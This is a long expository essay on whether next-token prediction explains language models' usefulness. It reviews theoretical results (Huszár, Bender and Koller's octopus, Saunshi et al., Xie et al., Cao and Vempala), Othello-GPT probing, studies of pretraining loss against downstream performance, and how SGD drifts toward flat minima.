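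Huszár also drops a simpler argument, that next-token prediction is the wrong objective and so can't produce a model that is good at anything else. He pictures two landscapes over the set of all possible models, one for the pretraining loss and one for usefulness, where lower is better in both. Their low points can be in different places. But if training from random starting weights tends to reach only some of the low points of the pretraining loss, and those happen to be useful models, the mismatch does little harm. Fine-tuning on human feedback can make the model more useful still, provided that pretraining has left it at a good starting point.

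More generally, he warns against confident claims about what language models can never do, partly because text can contain information, such as causal knowledge, that a learner could not work out by passively observing the events themselves.

### How much the new position explains

Huszár did not withdraw the mathematics of 2017. It is still true that models with the same likelihood can have representations of any quality. What he gave up was the step from "bad solutions exist" to "training is likely to find one". Let $U(\theta)$ be the usefulness of a solution $\theta$, and consider only solutions with the lowest possible loss. The usefulness to expect from training is

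$$\sum_{\theta} P(\theta\mid\text{training})\;U(\theta).$$

The 2017 argument was about which values of $U$ occur, and the loss does not limit them. But the sum also depends on how likely training is to reach each solution. Even if only one solution in a million were useful, maximum likelihood would work well as long as training reached a useful one 99% of the time.

So the new position requires only that some low-loss solutions are good and that training tends to find them. This is enough to answer the claim that maximum likelihood can't work, because an argument based only on the loss fails if training could have a helpful bias. The minimum-norm and maximum-margin results prove that training can have strong biases that aren't part of the loss.

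The bias of training is a much weaker explanation of why language models are useful. If researchers identify a bias only by its results, it is compatible with any results. Had GPT-3 been useless, one could equally have said that the bias was unhelpful. The minimum-norm theorem, by contrast, predicts $(1,1)$ before anyone runs the training and predicts a different answer for different starting weights. Huszár more or less concedes the point, writing that researchers don't yet understand these effects well or have a way to reason about them.

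A rival explanation, which Huszár passes over too quickly, is that the data break the symmetry between useful and useless tasks. People write about things that matter to them, so a large collection of text contains many translations, summaries and answers to questions, and very few examples of reversing every third word. Maximum likelihood gives more weight to what occurs more often. A defender of the objective-centred account could therefore argue that the loss and the data together favour useful tasks, and that Huszár gives the training process too much credit. GPT-3's success alone can't show which explanation is right, because it reflects the combined effect of the model's data, architecture and optimiser.

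The experiments on image classifiers don't settle the dispute either, because they test performance on new data of the same kind, while the dispute is about usefulness for other tasks. They make a helpful bias plausible but don't measure one in language models.

To turn the idea into an explanation, researchers would have to identify which property of a solution training favours, measure it without looking at downstream performance, and show that it predicts that performance when the loss is equal. In 2022, Liu and colleagues proposed one measurable candidate for language models, the flatness of the loss around a solution. In 2026, Teney and colleagues still wrote that the field lacks descriptors for comparing the biases of different architectures, and that matching an architecture to a dataset is largely trial and error.

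## From 2020: whether predicting text can teach anything else

Huszár had worried that training would find a useless model among many with the same likelihood. A helpful inductive bias would remove that worry, but it would not answer Bender and Koller's more basic objection, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way to learn meaning. If they are right, the limit lies in the data, and no architecture or optimiser can overcome it. Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, traces the dispute to a blog post and a long Twitter argument in 2018.

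### The octopus

Bender and Koller, in conference slides included in the University of Washington's *Neural language models*, define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, and write it as a set of pairs $(e,i)$, where $e$ is an expression and $i$ is the intent a speaker uses it to communicate. Understanding an expression means recovering $i$ from $e$ and the context. A corpus contains the expressions but not the intents.

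Bender and Koller's first example is a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but never shown what any program does. It should fail when asked for a program's output. They agree that the test is unfair, but their point is that it is unfair because the training data don't show what a computer is supposed to do with the code.

The second example gives the learner more intelligence and motivation:

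1. Two people, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable.
2. An octopus, O, taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns and learns which replies tend to follow which messages.
3. O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk about a pretty sunset goes well.
4. A announces a new invention, a coconut catapult. O doesn't know what a coconut is, but "Cool idea! Great job!" will do as a reply.
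5. A is being chased by a bear, has only a stick, and asks what to do. O has no useful advice.

In the slides, Bender and Koller use text from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as O's last reply. One attempt was "The bear is chasing me!" They conclude that O never learned meaning, and that its earlier replies made sense only because A, an active listener, made sense of them.

Current language models give sensible advice about bears because they have read a great deal about them, but this doesn't refute an argument about principle. If O's loss were the lowest possible on every conversation that A and B might have, the KL divergence would be zero, and O would give each possible answer to the message about the bear with the same probability as B. O fails because it has overheard too little about bears, which is a problem with its data and not with likelihood as an objective. Even with the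 lowest possible loss, if A asked whether it was raining on B's island, O would not know and could only give B's usual answers at their usual frequencies. A human eavesdropper would have the same problem.

Much also depends on how meaning is defined. If it is a relation to things outside language, then almost by definition text alone doesn't supply it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) connects the argument with the philosopher Paul Grice's older distinction between what an expression means in general and what a speaker intends by it on one occasion. A model could be useful for many tasks with only the general meaning. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, found no definitive reason to think either that such models could never understand language or that they would.

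### A formal version

The Java example doesn't account for the tests that programmers write. A reader who sees `assert x == 3` can infer that `x` probably equals 3, since people usually write assertions that will pass. Ordinary prose provides similar evidence if people prefer to write true sentences. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues asked whether such evidence is enough to learn meaning.

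They give the learner an oracle that answers only whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner must compute a representation of each expression that makes it possible to tell which expressions are equal in any given context.

Their first theorem covers languages in which an expression has the same value wherever it occurs, such as sums of whole numbers. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks the oracle whether each one equals the target, stopping at the first match. The representation is that string's position in the order. The first match for both `2+6` and `4+4` is `8`, so they get the same representation. The theorem does not cover languages with variables or pronouns, whose values can change with context.

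The second theorem is negative. Its example uses programs that contain a number $n$ and a function `leq()`, which returns whether $n$ is less than a constant $M$. The learner isn't given $M$, which may be infinite. Suppose it queries whether `leq()` equals `True` in programs with $n$ up to 1,000, and the answer is always yes. $M$ could still be 1,001 or infinite, and `leq()` returns different values in those two cases at $n=5{,}000$. However many queries the learner makes, some value of $M$ fits all the answers but makes the learner wrong for a larger $n$.

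The proof is correct, but it depends on requiring the learner to be perfect over an unlimited range of contexts. Merrill and colleagues point out that if $n$ has a known maximum, binary search finds what the learner needs, taking about 20 questions for a maximum of a million. The difficulty isn't specific to text, because someone who could run the same programs and read their output would also see only `True` and have to guess. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claim about natural language, although they expect it to be harder than code.

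Another reply starts from Huszár's remark that text can contain causal knowledge. Suppose a barometer reads low on 30% of days, and storms follow 80% of low readings and 10% of high ones. If the reading caused the storms, forcing a low reading every day would bring storms on 80% of days. If air pressure causes both, storms would still come on 31% of days. Both cases produce the same daily records, so a model trained only on those records could not distinguish them. A physics textbook, however, states that barometers respond to pressure, so a language model doesn't have to infer the cause from correlations between tokens. This works only for causal relations that somebody has already discovered and described reliably, but it undermines the claim that a model trained on correlations can't have causal knowledge.

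### Tasks that amount to completing a sentence

These replies show that text contains useful information. A defender of the objective-centred account must also show that a model has to learn this information to reach a low loss. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) gave the first such proof for language models in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*.

They noticed that many classification tasks can be rewritten as sentence completion. For example, one can decide whether a film review is positive by adding the words "This movie is" and comparing the probabilities of "good" and "boring" as the next word. More generally, each word $w$ in the vocabulary gets a weight $v_w$, and a text $s$ is classified by the sign of $\sum_w v_w\,p^*(w\mid s)$, where $p^*$ is the true distribution of the next word. They call a task *natural* if some set of weights, none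 larger than $B$ in absolute value, achieves a small classification loss $\tau$.

Now replace $p^*$ by a language model $p$ whose cross-entropy is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible. For a single text, the error in the score is at most

$$\Big|\sum_w v_w\big(p(w\mid s)-p^*(w\mid s)\big)\Big| \;\le\; B\sum_w\big|p(w\mid s)-p^*(w\mid s)\big| \;\le\; B\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p^*\|\,p\big]} .$$

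The last step is Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that bounds the distance between two distributions by their KL divergence. The divergence averages at most $\epsilon$ over the whole corpus, but it could be higher on the texts that matter for the task. If those texts make up a fraction $\gamma$ of the corpus, the average on them is at most $\epsilon/\gamma$. The result is

$$\text{task loss} \;\le\; \tau + \sqrt{\frac{2B^2\epsilon}{\gamma}} .$$

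This guarantee is strictly objective-centred. Like Lee and colleagues', it concerns the model's outputs, so it holds for every architecture and optimiser.

The bound also suggests why prompts help. Suppose a smiley follows positive reviews with probability 0.02, and a frowning face follows negative ones equally often. The classification loss here is zero only when the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1, so the weights must be 50. With $\epsilon=0.01$ nats and $\gamma=1$, the square root is 7.1, which makes the bound useless because a classifier that always gives a score of zero has a loss of 1. If adding the words "This movie is" puts half of the probability on adjectives that reveal the sentiment, weights of 2 are enough and the square root falls to 0.28.

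But reviews are only a small part of a general corpus. With $\gamma=0.001$, the 0.28 becomes 8.9. The small GPT-2 model in the experiments is also certainly more than 0.01 nats from the optimum, since larger versions predict much better. The bound is therefore better evidence for a mechanism than for the performance of any real model. It is also a worst-case bound over where a model makes its errors. Saunshi and colleagues prove a sharper version in which $\gamma$ depends on how the errors spread over the corpus, and they say that the model's inductive biases may make this $\gamma$ more favourable.

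The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the task is natural, which they tested directly. The next table gives the accuracy of linear classifiers on GPT-2's outputs for film sentiment (two classes) and news topics (four classes).

| What the classifier uses | Sentiment | Sentiment, with prompt | Topic | Topic, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden vector $h$ | 87.5% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.1% |
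| Average word vector, weighted by predicted probability | 83.3% | 87.3% | 84.6% | 88.2% |
| Probabilities of at most 30 relevant words | 82.6% | 85.4% | 83.8% | 86.1% |
| Probabilities of one or two words per class | 78.7% | 79.1% | 75.4% | 75.1% |
| Random mixtures of all the probabilities | 67.5% | 76.4% | 58.5% | 63.7% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 91.4% | 92.3% | 94.5% | 94.4% |

Thirty word probabilities do nearly as well as the average word vector, so these tasks seem to be natural. For real models, which have far fewer dimensions than words, the theorem applies to the average word vector. Saunshi and colleagues extend it to the hidden vector $h$ by assuming a linear relation between the two, but in GPT-2 the best linear fit leaves 18% to 39% of the squared length unexplained. $h$ also does better than the theory predicts, so something about it makes it more useful than the features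 the loss is known to determine.

### In-context learning as inference

GPT-3 surprised Huszár by picking up tasks from a few examples in the prompt, which sentence completion doesn't obviously explain. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) describe a kind of training text from which a perfect next-token predictor would have to learn to do this.

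In their setting, each document has a hidden *concept*, such as the format of a short biography, in which a name comes first, then a nationality and an occupation. The concept fixes the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unobserved states and emits a token from each. To predict the next token well, a model has to work out the concept from the text so far. Its prediction is an average over concepts $\theta$:

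$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) = \sum_\theta p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt},\theta)\;p(\theta\mid\text{prompt}) .$$

A user might then prompt the model with "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", with a line break after each example. If each complete example is three times as likely under the biography concept as under its only rival, and the two concepts start out equally likely, four examples would make the odds 81 to 1 in favor of the biography concept. The model would in effect have learned the task without any change to its weights.

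The difficulty is that no real biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The prompt is an improbable document under every concept, and the awkward joins could mislead the inference. Xie and colleagues prove that, as the number of examples grows, the predictions become as accurate as possible if

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta) \;>\; \epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}} \qquad\text{for every other concept } \theta .$$

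The left side is the evidence for the right concept $\theta^*$ in an example of $k$ tokens, and the right side is the most that the start of an example and the join before it can count against that concept. In the numerical case, the evidence is $\ln 3\approx1.1$ nats per example. If the joins could subtract up to 0.5 nats per example, at least 0.6 would remain, so ten examples would give odds of about 400 to 1. If they could subtract 1.5, the theorem would not apply. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per join.

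The argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The training text must be a mixture of concepts that includes the one in the prompt, and the model must fit the distribution of that text exactly. Xie and colleagues tested the first with artificial text from five concepts. Transformers and LSTMs trained on this text learned in context, but transformers trained on text from a single concept or on random transitions did not. In-context learning also failed on prompts from concepts missing from the training text.

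The second assumption is never quite true of a trained model, and the experiments suggest that this matters. These results are for a vocabulary of 50 tokens and prompts with 64 examples:

| Model | Loss on unseen text | In-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

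The gap between the two larger transformers is within the margin of error. The LSTM leads both by more than that margin, even though its loss is slightly higher and it has far fewer parameters. Xie and colleagues suggest that an LSTM works somewhat like a hidden Markov model, which would be a helpful inductive bias on this text. These prompts are such rare sequences that they barely affect the loss, so a bias can change how a model handles them without changing its loss much. Researchers have since built near-perfect predictors that don't learn in context at all.

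### Latent variables again

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining*, prove a guarantee for maximum likelihood in general, including the latent-variable models that Huszár wrote about in 2017. An input $x$ and its label $y$ are related only through a latent $z$. Pretraining fits a model of $x$ and $z$ to $m$ unlabelled inputs by maximum likelihood, and a second stage uses $n$ labelled examples to learn how $y$ depends on $z$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess error is at most

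$$\sqrt{\frac{C_\Phi}{m}}+\sqrt{\frac{C_\Psi}{n}} ,$$

where $C_\Phi$ measures the complexity of the class of latent-variable models and $C_\Psi$ that of the class of predictors from $z$ to $y$. Without pretraining, the corresponding bound is $\sqrt{C_{\Phi\circ\Psi}/n}$, in which the scarce labelled examples have to pay for both.

In one of their cases, the data form $K$ round clusters in $d$ dimensions, and the label depends on the cluster. With 100 dimensions, 10 clusters, a million unlabelled inputs and 1,000 labelled ones, the bound is about $0.03+0.10=0.13$, compared with 1 for the labelled data alone.

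This is consistent with the proof that a perfect likelihood leaves the latent undetermined, because Ge and colleagues add an assumption, which they call an informative condition. It requires that, for some constant $\kappa$, any model whose distribution of $x$ is within a distance $\delta$ of the true one also has a joint distribution of $x$ and $z$ within $\kappa\delta$ of the true one, apart from changes that don't affect the downstream task. Swapping the names of two clusters is one such change. Rotating the latents, which worried Locatello and colleagues, is another if the downstream predictor is linear and can rotate its weights to match.

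The result depends entirely on this condition, which more or less assumes that Huszár's problem doesn't arise. Ge and colleagues say that something like it is necessary, and give a counterexample in which $x$ is standard normal noise and $z=Ax$ for an unknown matrix $A$. The distribution of $x$ is the same for every $A$, so no amount of unlabelled data reveals anything about $z$. They prove that the condition holds for some simple models, but the requirements can be severe. The cluster centres in the example above must be about 1,500 standard deviations apart. Text may well satisfy some version of the condition, but their examples don't include a language model.

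### Any test that catches the model could improve it

A different strategy is to ask what must be true of a model once training can't lower its loss any further. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) shows that, under some conditions, such a model's writing is hard to tell from real text, even over long passages.

A test takes a passage and the $k$ tokens after it, and outputs 1 if it finds a fault in those tokens and 0 otherwise. It might check grammar, or whether the steps of a calculation are correct. The model continues passages of real text by $k$ tokens. If the test finds faults in 30% of the model's continuations and 10% of the real ones, its *advantage* is the difference, $\alpha=0.2$.

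Anyone who knows the test can use it to improve the model. Let $d$ be the output of the test. Take the model's probability $q$ for each block of $k$ tokens, reduce it if the block fails, and rescale:

$$q'(\text{block}\mid\text{prefix}) = \frac{q(\text{block}\mid\text{prefix})\;e^{-\alpha d}}{Z} .$$

In the example, $Z = 0.7+0.3\,e^{-0.2}\approx 0.946$. Faulty blocks lose a factor of $e^{-0.2}$, and dividing by $Z$ makes all blocks slightly more probable. The average log-probability of real text therefore changes by

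$$-0.2\times0.1-\ln 0.946 \approx 0.036 \text{ nats per block},$$

and the share of faulty blocks falls from 30% to 26%. Cao and Vempala call this boosting. Blocks that overlap can't all change at once, so they divide the document into separate blocks, choosing the starting point that gives the largest gain. They prove that the loss per token always falls by at least $\alpha^2/4k$.

Suppose the best model of a certain size has a loss of $L$, and the best model of a slightly larger size has a loss that is lower than $L$ by less than $\epsilon^2/4k$. Then no simple test can have an advantage above $\epsilon$ against the smaller model. If one did, boosting would produce a model of the larger size with a lower loss than the best model of that size, which is impossible. Minimising the loss accounts for every such test, so nobody has to know what the tests are.

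The loss can't keep falling by that much at every increase in size, because it starts at no more than $\ln|\Sigma|$, where $|\Sigma|$ is the number of different tokens, and can't go below zero. With 100 tokens, $k=20$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, a drop of $\epsilon^2/4k=0.000125$ can happen at most about 37,000 times. Cao and Vempala choose the first size at random from a list ten times as long, so with probability at least 0.9 the first two sizes they try are enough.

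Their main theorem is about recurrent neural networks, the family that includes LSTMs. The procedure gives a network against which no test has an advantage above $\epsilon$, as long as a recurrent network with at most $\ell$ nodes and a limited running time can carry out the test. The size of the model is at most a constant times

$$\frac{k^2(k+\ell)}{\epsilon^4},$$

however long the documents are.

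Pinsker's inequality already implies that a model with nearly the lowest possible loss passes such tests. The theorem also covers models too small to get near that loss, whose errors might be expected to accumulate over a long passage. A grader for a downstream task is one such test. For example, if a small network can check derivations, the model's derivations will be correct about as often as those in its training text.

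The theorem's main assumption is that the model has the lowest loss of any network within the limits on size and running time. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee that, and networks of equal size with a higher loss may fail tests that the best one passes. The theorem also doesn't cover transformers, which most current language models use. And since the advantage is an average over passages of real text, a model can do badly on rare kinds of prompt and still pass.

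Running time is another limit. To turn boosted blocks back into predictions of single tokens, the network goes through every possible block of $k$ tokens, and repeated boosting multiplies the computation. The bound on running time is proportional to $(k2^k)^{O(k/\epsilon^2)}$. If $k=20$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and the hidden constant is 1, this expression has more than 14,000 digits.

Cao and Vempala think that some drawback of this kind is unavoidable, and give factoring as the reason. Consider documents that state a large number and then its prime factors. A program can write them easily by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A next-token predictor has to continue from "The prime factors of 49990139543 are", and for large enough numbers no known method does this in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. But checking the answer takes only a multiplication and a test for primes. So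 a simple test will distinguish the output of any model with a realistic running time from the real documents, and the lowest loss that practical models can reach on these documents stays well above the entropy of the text.

### What the loss says about the vectors

Cao and Vempala's theorem is about the text a model writes, and it holds whatever the model's internal vectors look like. Wang (2026) studies those vectors in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*.

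The idea is an old one in linguistics, that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Let $H(v_1,v_2)$ be the Hellinger distance between the contexts in which two tokens occur, which is 0 if the contexts have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Let $D$ be the squared distance between the tokens' vectors $u_{v_1}$ and $u_{v_2}$ in the output layer. Wang proves that

$$\sqrt{1-e^{-cD}}-\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{p_m}} \;\le\; H(v_1,v_2) \;\le\; \sqrt{1-e^{-CD}}+\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{p_m}} ,$$

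where $c$ and $C$ are positive constants, $\epsilon$ is the model's prediction error, and $p_m$ is the frequency of the rarer token. If $\epsilon$ is small, tokens with nearby vectors must occur in similar contexts, and tokens with distant vectors must occur in different ones. In a small simulation with 16 groups of tokens, the correlation between the two kinds of distance was 0.79.

The result depends on $\epsilon$ being much smaller than $p_m$. With an error of 0.01 nats, the error term is at least 1 for any token that makes up 1% of the text or less, and the inequality is then uninformative. Almost every word in a language is rarer than that. So the theorem explains why an extremely accurate predictor would have a meaningful geometry, but real models apparently develop one long before their error is small enough for the theorem to guarantee it.

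Wang also derives guarantees for later use in generation and linear probes. In generation, a model with low error must put most of its probability on the plausible next tokens, a property similar to coverage, which concerns whole responses. If only 20 of 50,000 tokens are plausible, a term in the error bound for later training on rewards falls from $\ln 50{,}000\approx10.8$ to $\ln 20\approx3.0$. For linear probes, part of the error comes from pretraining and the rest from the limited number of labelled examples. The pretraining part is small only under what Wang calls compatibility conditions, which roughly require that the representation already arranges contexts so that a linear function can distinguish the classes.

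Those conditions are necessary because, as Wang acknowledges, token prediction generally determines a family of equivalent representations rather than a single one. Wang proposes that the architecture selects among them, because an encoder that applies the same block of layers repeatedly favours representations that it can rebuild stably from their context. So even this theory, which is meant to explain why the objective succeeds, relies partly on inductive bias.

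### Othello-GPT

None of these proofs shows that a trained network represents the process that produced its data. In 2022 Li, Hopkins and colleagues looked for such a representation in *Emergent World Representations*, using the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. The researchers trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games written as lists of moves. They gave it neither the board nor the rules, much as the octopus never saw the islands. After training, only about 0.01% of the moves it predicted were illegal.

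They then trained probes to predict from the hidden vectors whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about 20% of the time, which was not much better than linear probes did on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, so the researchers also intervened. They adjusted the hidden vectors until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked equally well for boards that can't occur in a real game, so memorized training positions alone can't explain the result. This is strong evidence that the board representation affects the network's predictions.

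*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes are about 99% accurate when they classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network did have a simple representation of the board, but in terms that the first researchers hadn't tried. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that many of the network's neurons follow narrow rules about a few neighbouring squares. The network seems to work out the state of the board using many such rules rather than one general procedure for updating it.

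Othello also favours the objective-centred account more than language does. The moves determine the board exactly, and the board determines which moves are legal, so a predictor can hardly reach a very low loss without tracking the board in some form. Text constrains the world it describes much more loosely. Bender and Koller could add that the researchers linked the vectors to real discs when they labelled the squares for the probe. That is a fair point about meaning as Bender and Koller define it, but the labelling doesn't affect how well the network predicts legal moves.

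## From 2022: equal pretraining loss, unequal later performance

Language model developers rarely have time to test every pretraining run on every later task, so they usually compare runs by their loss on held-out text and keep the one with the lowest. This is sensible if the objective-centred account is roughly right. Since 2022 researchers have checked that account by testing whether models with lower loss do better on later tasks, and by looking for models with equal loss that perform differently.

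### The case for loss as a guide

Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss had equal scores, but their models shared a corpus, a tokenizer and an architecture. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared about 30 public models from different organisations, which differed in all three. It measured loss in bits per character, because loss per token depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. A model with tokens twice as long has about twice the loss per token even if it predicts the text equally well. Average benchmark scores rose almost linearly as the loss fell, with a correlation of about −0.95.

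That correlation is very strong, but the models ranged from weak to strong, so two models with nearly equal losses could still have real differences.

Lower loss can also indicate better performance among fine-tuned models. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested this at Baseten, a company that adapts models for business customers. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model and a Llama model, each with about 8 billion parameters, on four customer tasks with many combinations of learning rate and batch size, and scored 224 runs. For a given model and fine-tuning method, runs with lower loss on the task's test text tended to score higher, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88.

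The ranking was much less reliable across families. Among nine models that the team hadn't yet fine-tuned, the pooled correlation was only −0.35. On some tasks, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but scored worse. The families use different tokenizers, so part of this may be a measurement problem. Loss seems to work best as a guide among similarly trained models, which also share most of their inductive bias.

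### When a lower loss doesn't help

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed published results and found that downstream performance improved predictably with scale in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could also change the trend. Irregular trends are weak evidence that loss is a poor guide to what a model has learned, because a coarse test score can stall or jump while the model itself improves smoothly.

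In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that more pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version with more pretraining did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. Springer and colleagues think long pretraining makes the weights more sensitive to any later change, so fine-tuning damages more of what the model had learned.

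Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, found similar results with models trained on molecules written as strings of symbols. They varied the number of parameters from 60,000 to 204 million and the amount of data from 0.7 to 42.4 billion tokens, and tested the models on 36 tasks, such as predicting a molecule's physical properties. The pretraining loss fell steadily with more parameters, more data or longer training. Larger models usually did better downstream, but with longer training, results after fine-tuning soon levelled off and linear probes tended to get worse. On 26 of the 36 tasks, a lower pretraining loss during the run was associated with worse probe results.

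The loss on the test molecules fell too, so the models were getting better at predicting these strings while their representations became less useful to a linear classifier. This is evidence against blaming the decline on a mismatch between the pretraining and test molecules.

*LaBraM at Scale* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models of brain-wave recordings. One of its models averaged 59.05% accuracy on 23 tasks when the researchers fine-tuned a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from partway through pretraining, and 57.07% when they used the last one they evaluated. They picked the earlier checkpoint by its downstream score, which biases the comparison somewhat in its favor. Which model did better also depended on the evaluation method. In about a quarter of pairwise comparisons between pretrained models, the one that did better under a linear probe did worse after fine-tuning.

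All these comparisons involve models with different losses. They show that minimising the loss further can be a mistake, but they don't test models with equal loss.

### Three ways to reach the same loss

Liu and colleagues designed experiments for that case in 2022. With ordinary text nobody knows how low the loss can go, so they used artificial text from three sources whose probabilities they could compute exactly:

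- a random grammar, which builds each sentence by expanding hidden symbols in a tree
- a hidden Markov model
- OPT, an existing language model, restricted to its 2,000 most frequent tokens

Fresh text could be generated without limit, so the models did not have to memorise any of it. They were trained to predict a hidden token from the rest of the sentence. This differs from next-token prediction in using context on both sides, but the loss is still a cross-entropy.

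For the first two sources, the downstream tasks were to predict a hidden part of the generating process, such as the symbol at a certain place in the tree. For the OPT text, they included judging the sentiment of film reviews.

Liu and colleagues aimed for what they call the *saturation regime*, in which a model's output probabilities equal the true ones. All models in this regime have the same loss, because it equals the entropy of the data. This lowest possible loss was 3.196 nats for the grammar, 3.758 for the hidden Markov model and 1.865 for the OPT text. The trained models came very close to these values, and the researchers found three ways to make models with nearly equal loss perform differently on downstream tasks.

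The simplest way to improve downstream accuracy at the same pretraining loss was to keep training. After the loss had stopped improving, accuracy rose another 1.6 points on one grammar task and 4.0 points on one task from the hidden Markov model.

They also varied the size of the model. Among models with almost the same loss, the larger ones did better under a linear probe, by 6.9 points on the grammar, 4.5 on the hidden Markov model and 2.0 on the OPT text. A large transformer can imitate a small one, for example by setting its extra weights to zero, so the small model's poorer solution was available to the large model at the same loss. Training produced a better one, which suggests that the training algorithm contributes to the gap even though the architectures differ.

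The third way was sabotage. The researchers added a second objective that deliberately made the representations worse for downstream tasks while keeping the pretraining loss where it was. These are the results for a transformer with 235 million parameters on two of the grammar tasks, along with a model that they never had to train:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
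| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The sabotaged model has the same architecture as the normal one and a loss only 0.002 nats higher, but it did about seven points worse on both tasks. On task B it did worse than a normally trained model with 9 million parameters.

The look-up table is a hypothetical network whose representation of a sentence is the list of correct probabilities for the hidden token, which the output layer passes on unchanged. A large enough transformer could implement it, and its loss is the lowest possible. The researchers knew the true probabilities, so they could train a probe on them without building the network, and this representation did worst on both tasks.

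This result poses a problem for the guarantee that Saunshi, Malladi and Arora proved in 2020, which assumes that a linear classifier can solve the downstream task from the true probabilities. Here a linear classifier did much better with the hidden vectors of an ordinary transformer than with the true probabilities, so the vectors give it access to useful information that the probabilities don't. Differences in loss can't explain why the model with a perfect loss came last, although a defender of the objective-centred account might attribute the other differences in the table to the last few thousandths of a nat.

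I put more weight on the first two ways than on the third, because longer training and larger models are ordinary choices. The adversarial result required deliberate sabotage, so it proves that bad solutions exist but doesn't show that normal training is in danger of finding one. The data were artificial, though, and Liu and colleagues say that reaching the saturation regime on real large-scale text was too expensive at the time.

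### Flatness

To explain the differences, Liu and colleagues looked at the shape of the loss around each solution. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, while at a sharp one they raise it a lot. The measure they used is the trace of the Hessian. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and its trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. If one adds independent random noise of variance $s^2$ to every weight, the loss at a minimum rises on average by about

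$$\tfrac12 s^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,[\nabla^2 L(\theta)],$$

so a smaller trace means a flatter minimum.

Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and gives token A a probability of $\sigma(ab)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Let the true probability be 0.731, which is $\sigma(1)$. Every pair with $ab=1$ then has the lowest possible loss, 0.582 nats. The trace at such a point is $0.197\,(a^2+b^2)$. It is 0.39 at $(1,1)$ and 3.16 at $(4,\,0.25)$, so the second solution is about eight times as sharp.

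Now run stochastic gradient descent from $(4,\,0.25)$, with one random token per step. Let $y$ be 1 if the token is A and 0 if it is B, let $g=\sigma(ab)-y$, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate. The update is

$$a' = a-\eta\,g\,b, \qquad b' = b-\eta\,g\,a,$$

and multiplying out gives

$$a'^2-b'^2 = (1-\eta^2g^2)\,(a^2-b^2).$$

The gap between $a^2$ and $b^2$ shrinks a little whichever token comes up. The loss keeps $ab$ close to 1, so the weights move along the curve of perfect solutions towards $(1,1)$, the flattest of them. With $\eta=0.1$, the gap halves about every 350 steps while the loss barely changes.

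The slide continues because the next token is random even for a perfect model, so $g$ is never zero. In a classification problem where every label is certain, $g$ would shrink towards zero and the weights would eventually stop. Liu and colleagues prove the general version. They start training at a perfect solution, assume that the perfect solutions form a smooth connected surface, and show that for small learning rates SGD follows

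$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\tfrac14\,\nabla_{\Gamma}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,[\nabla^2 L(\theta)],$$

where $\nabla_\Gamma$ is the gradient along the surface and $t$ is the number of steps times $\eta^2$. In other words, SGD slowly minimises the trace without leaving the lowest loss. Halving the learning rate makes this take four times as many steps.

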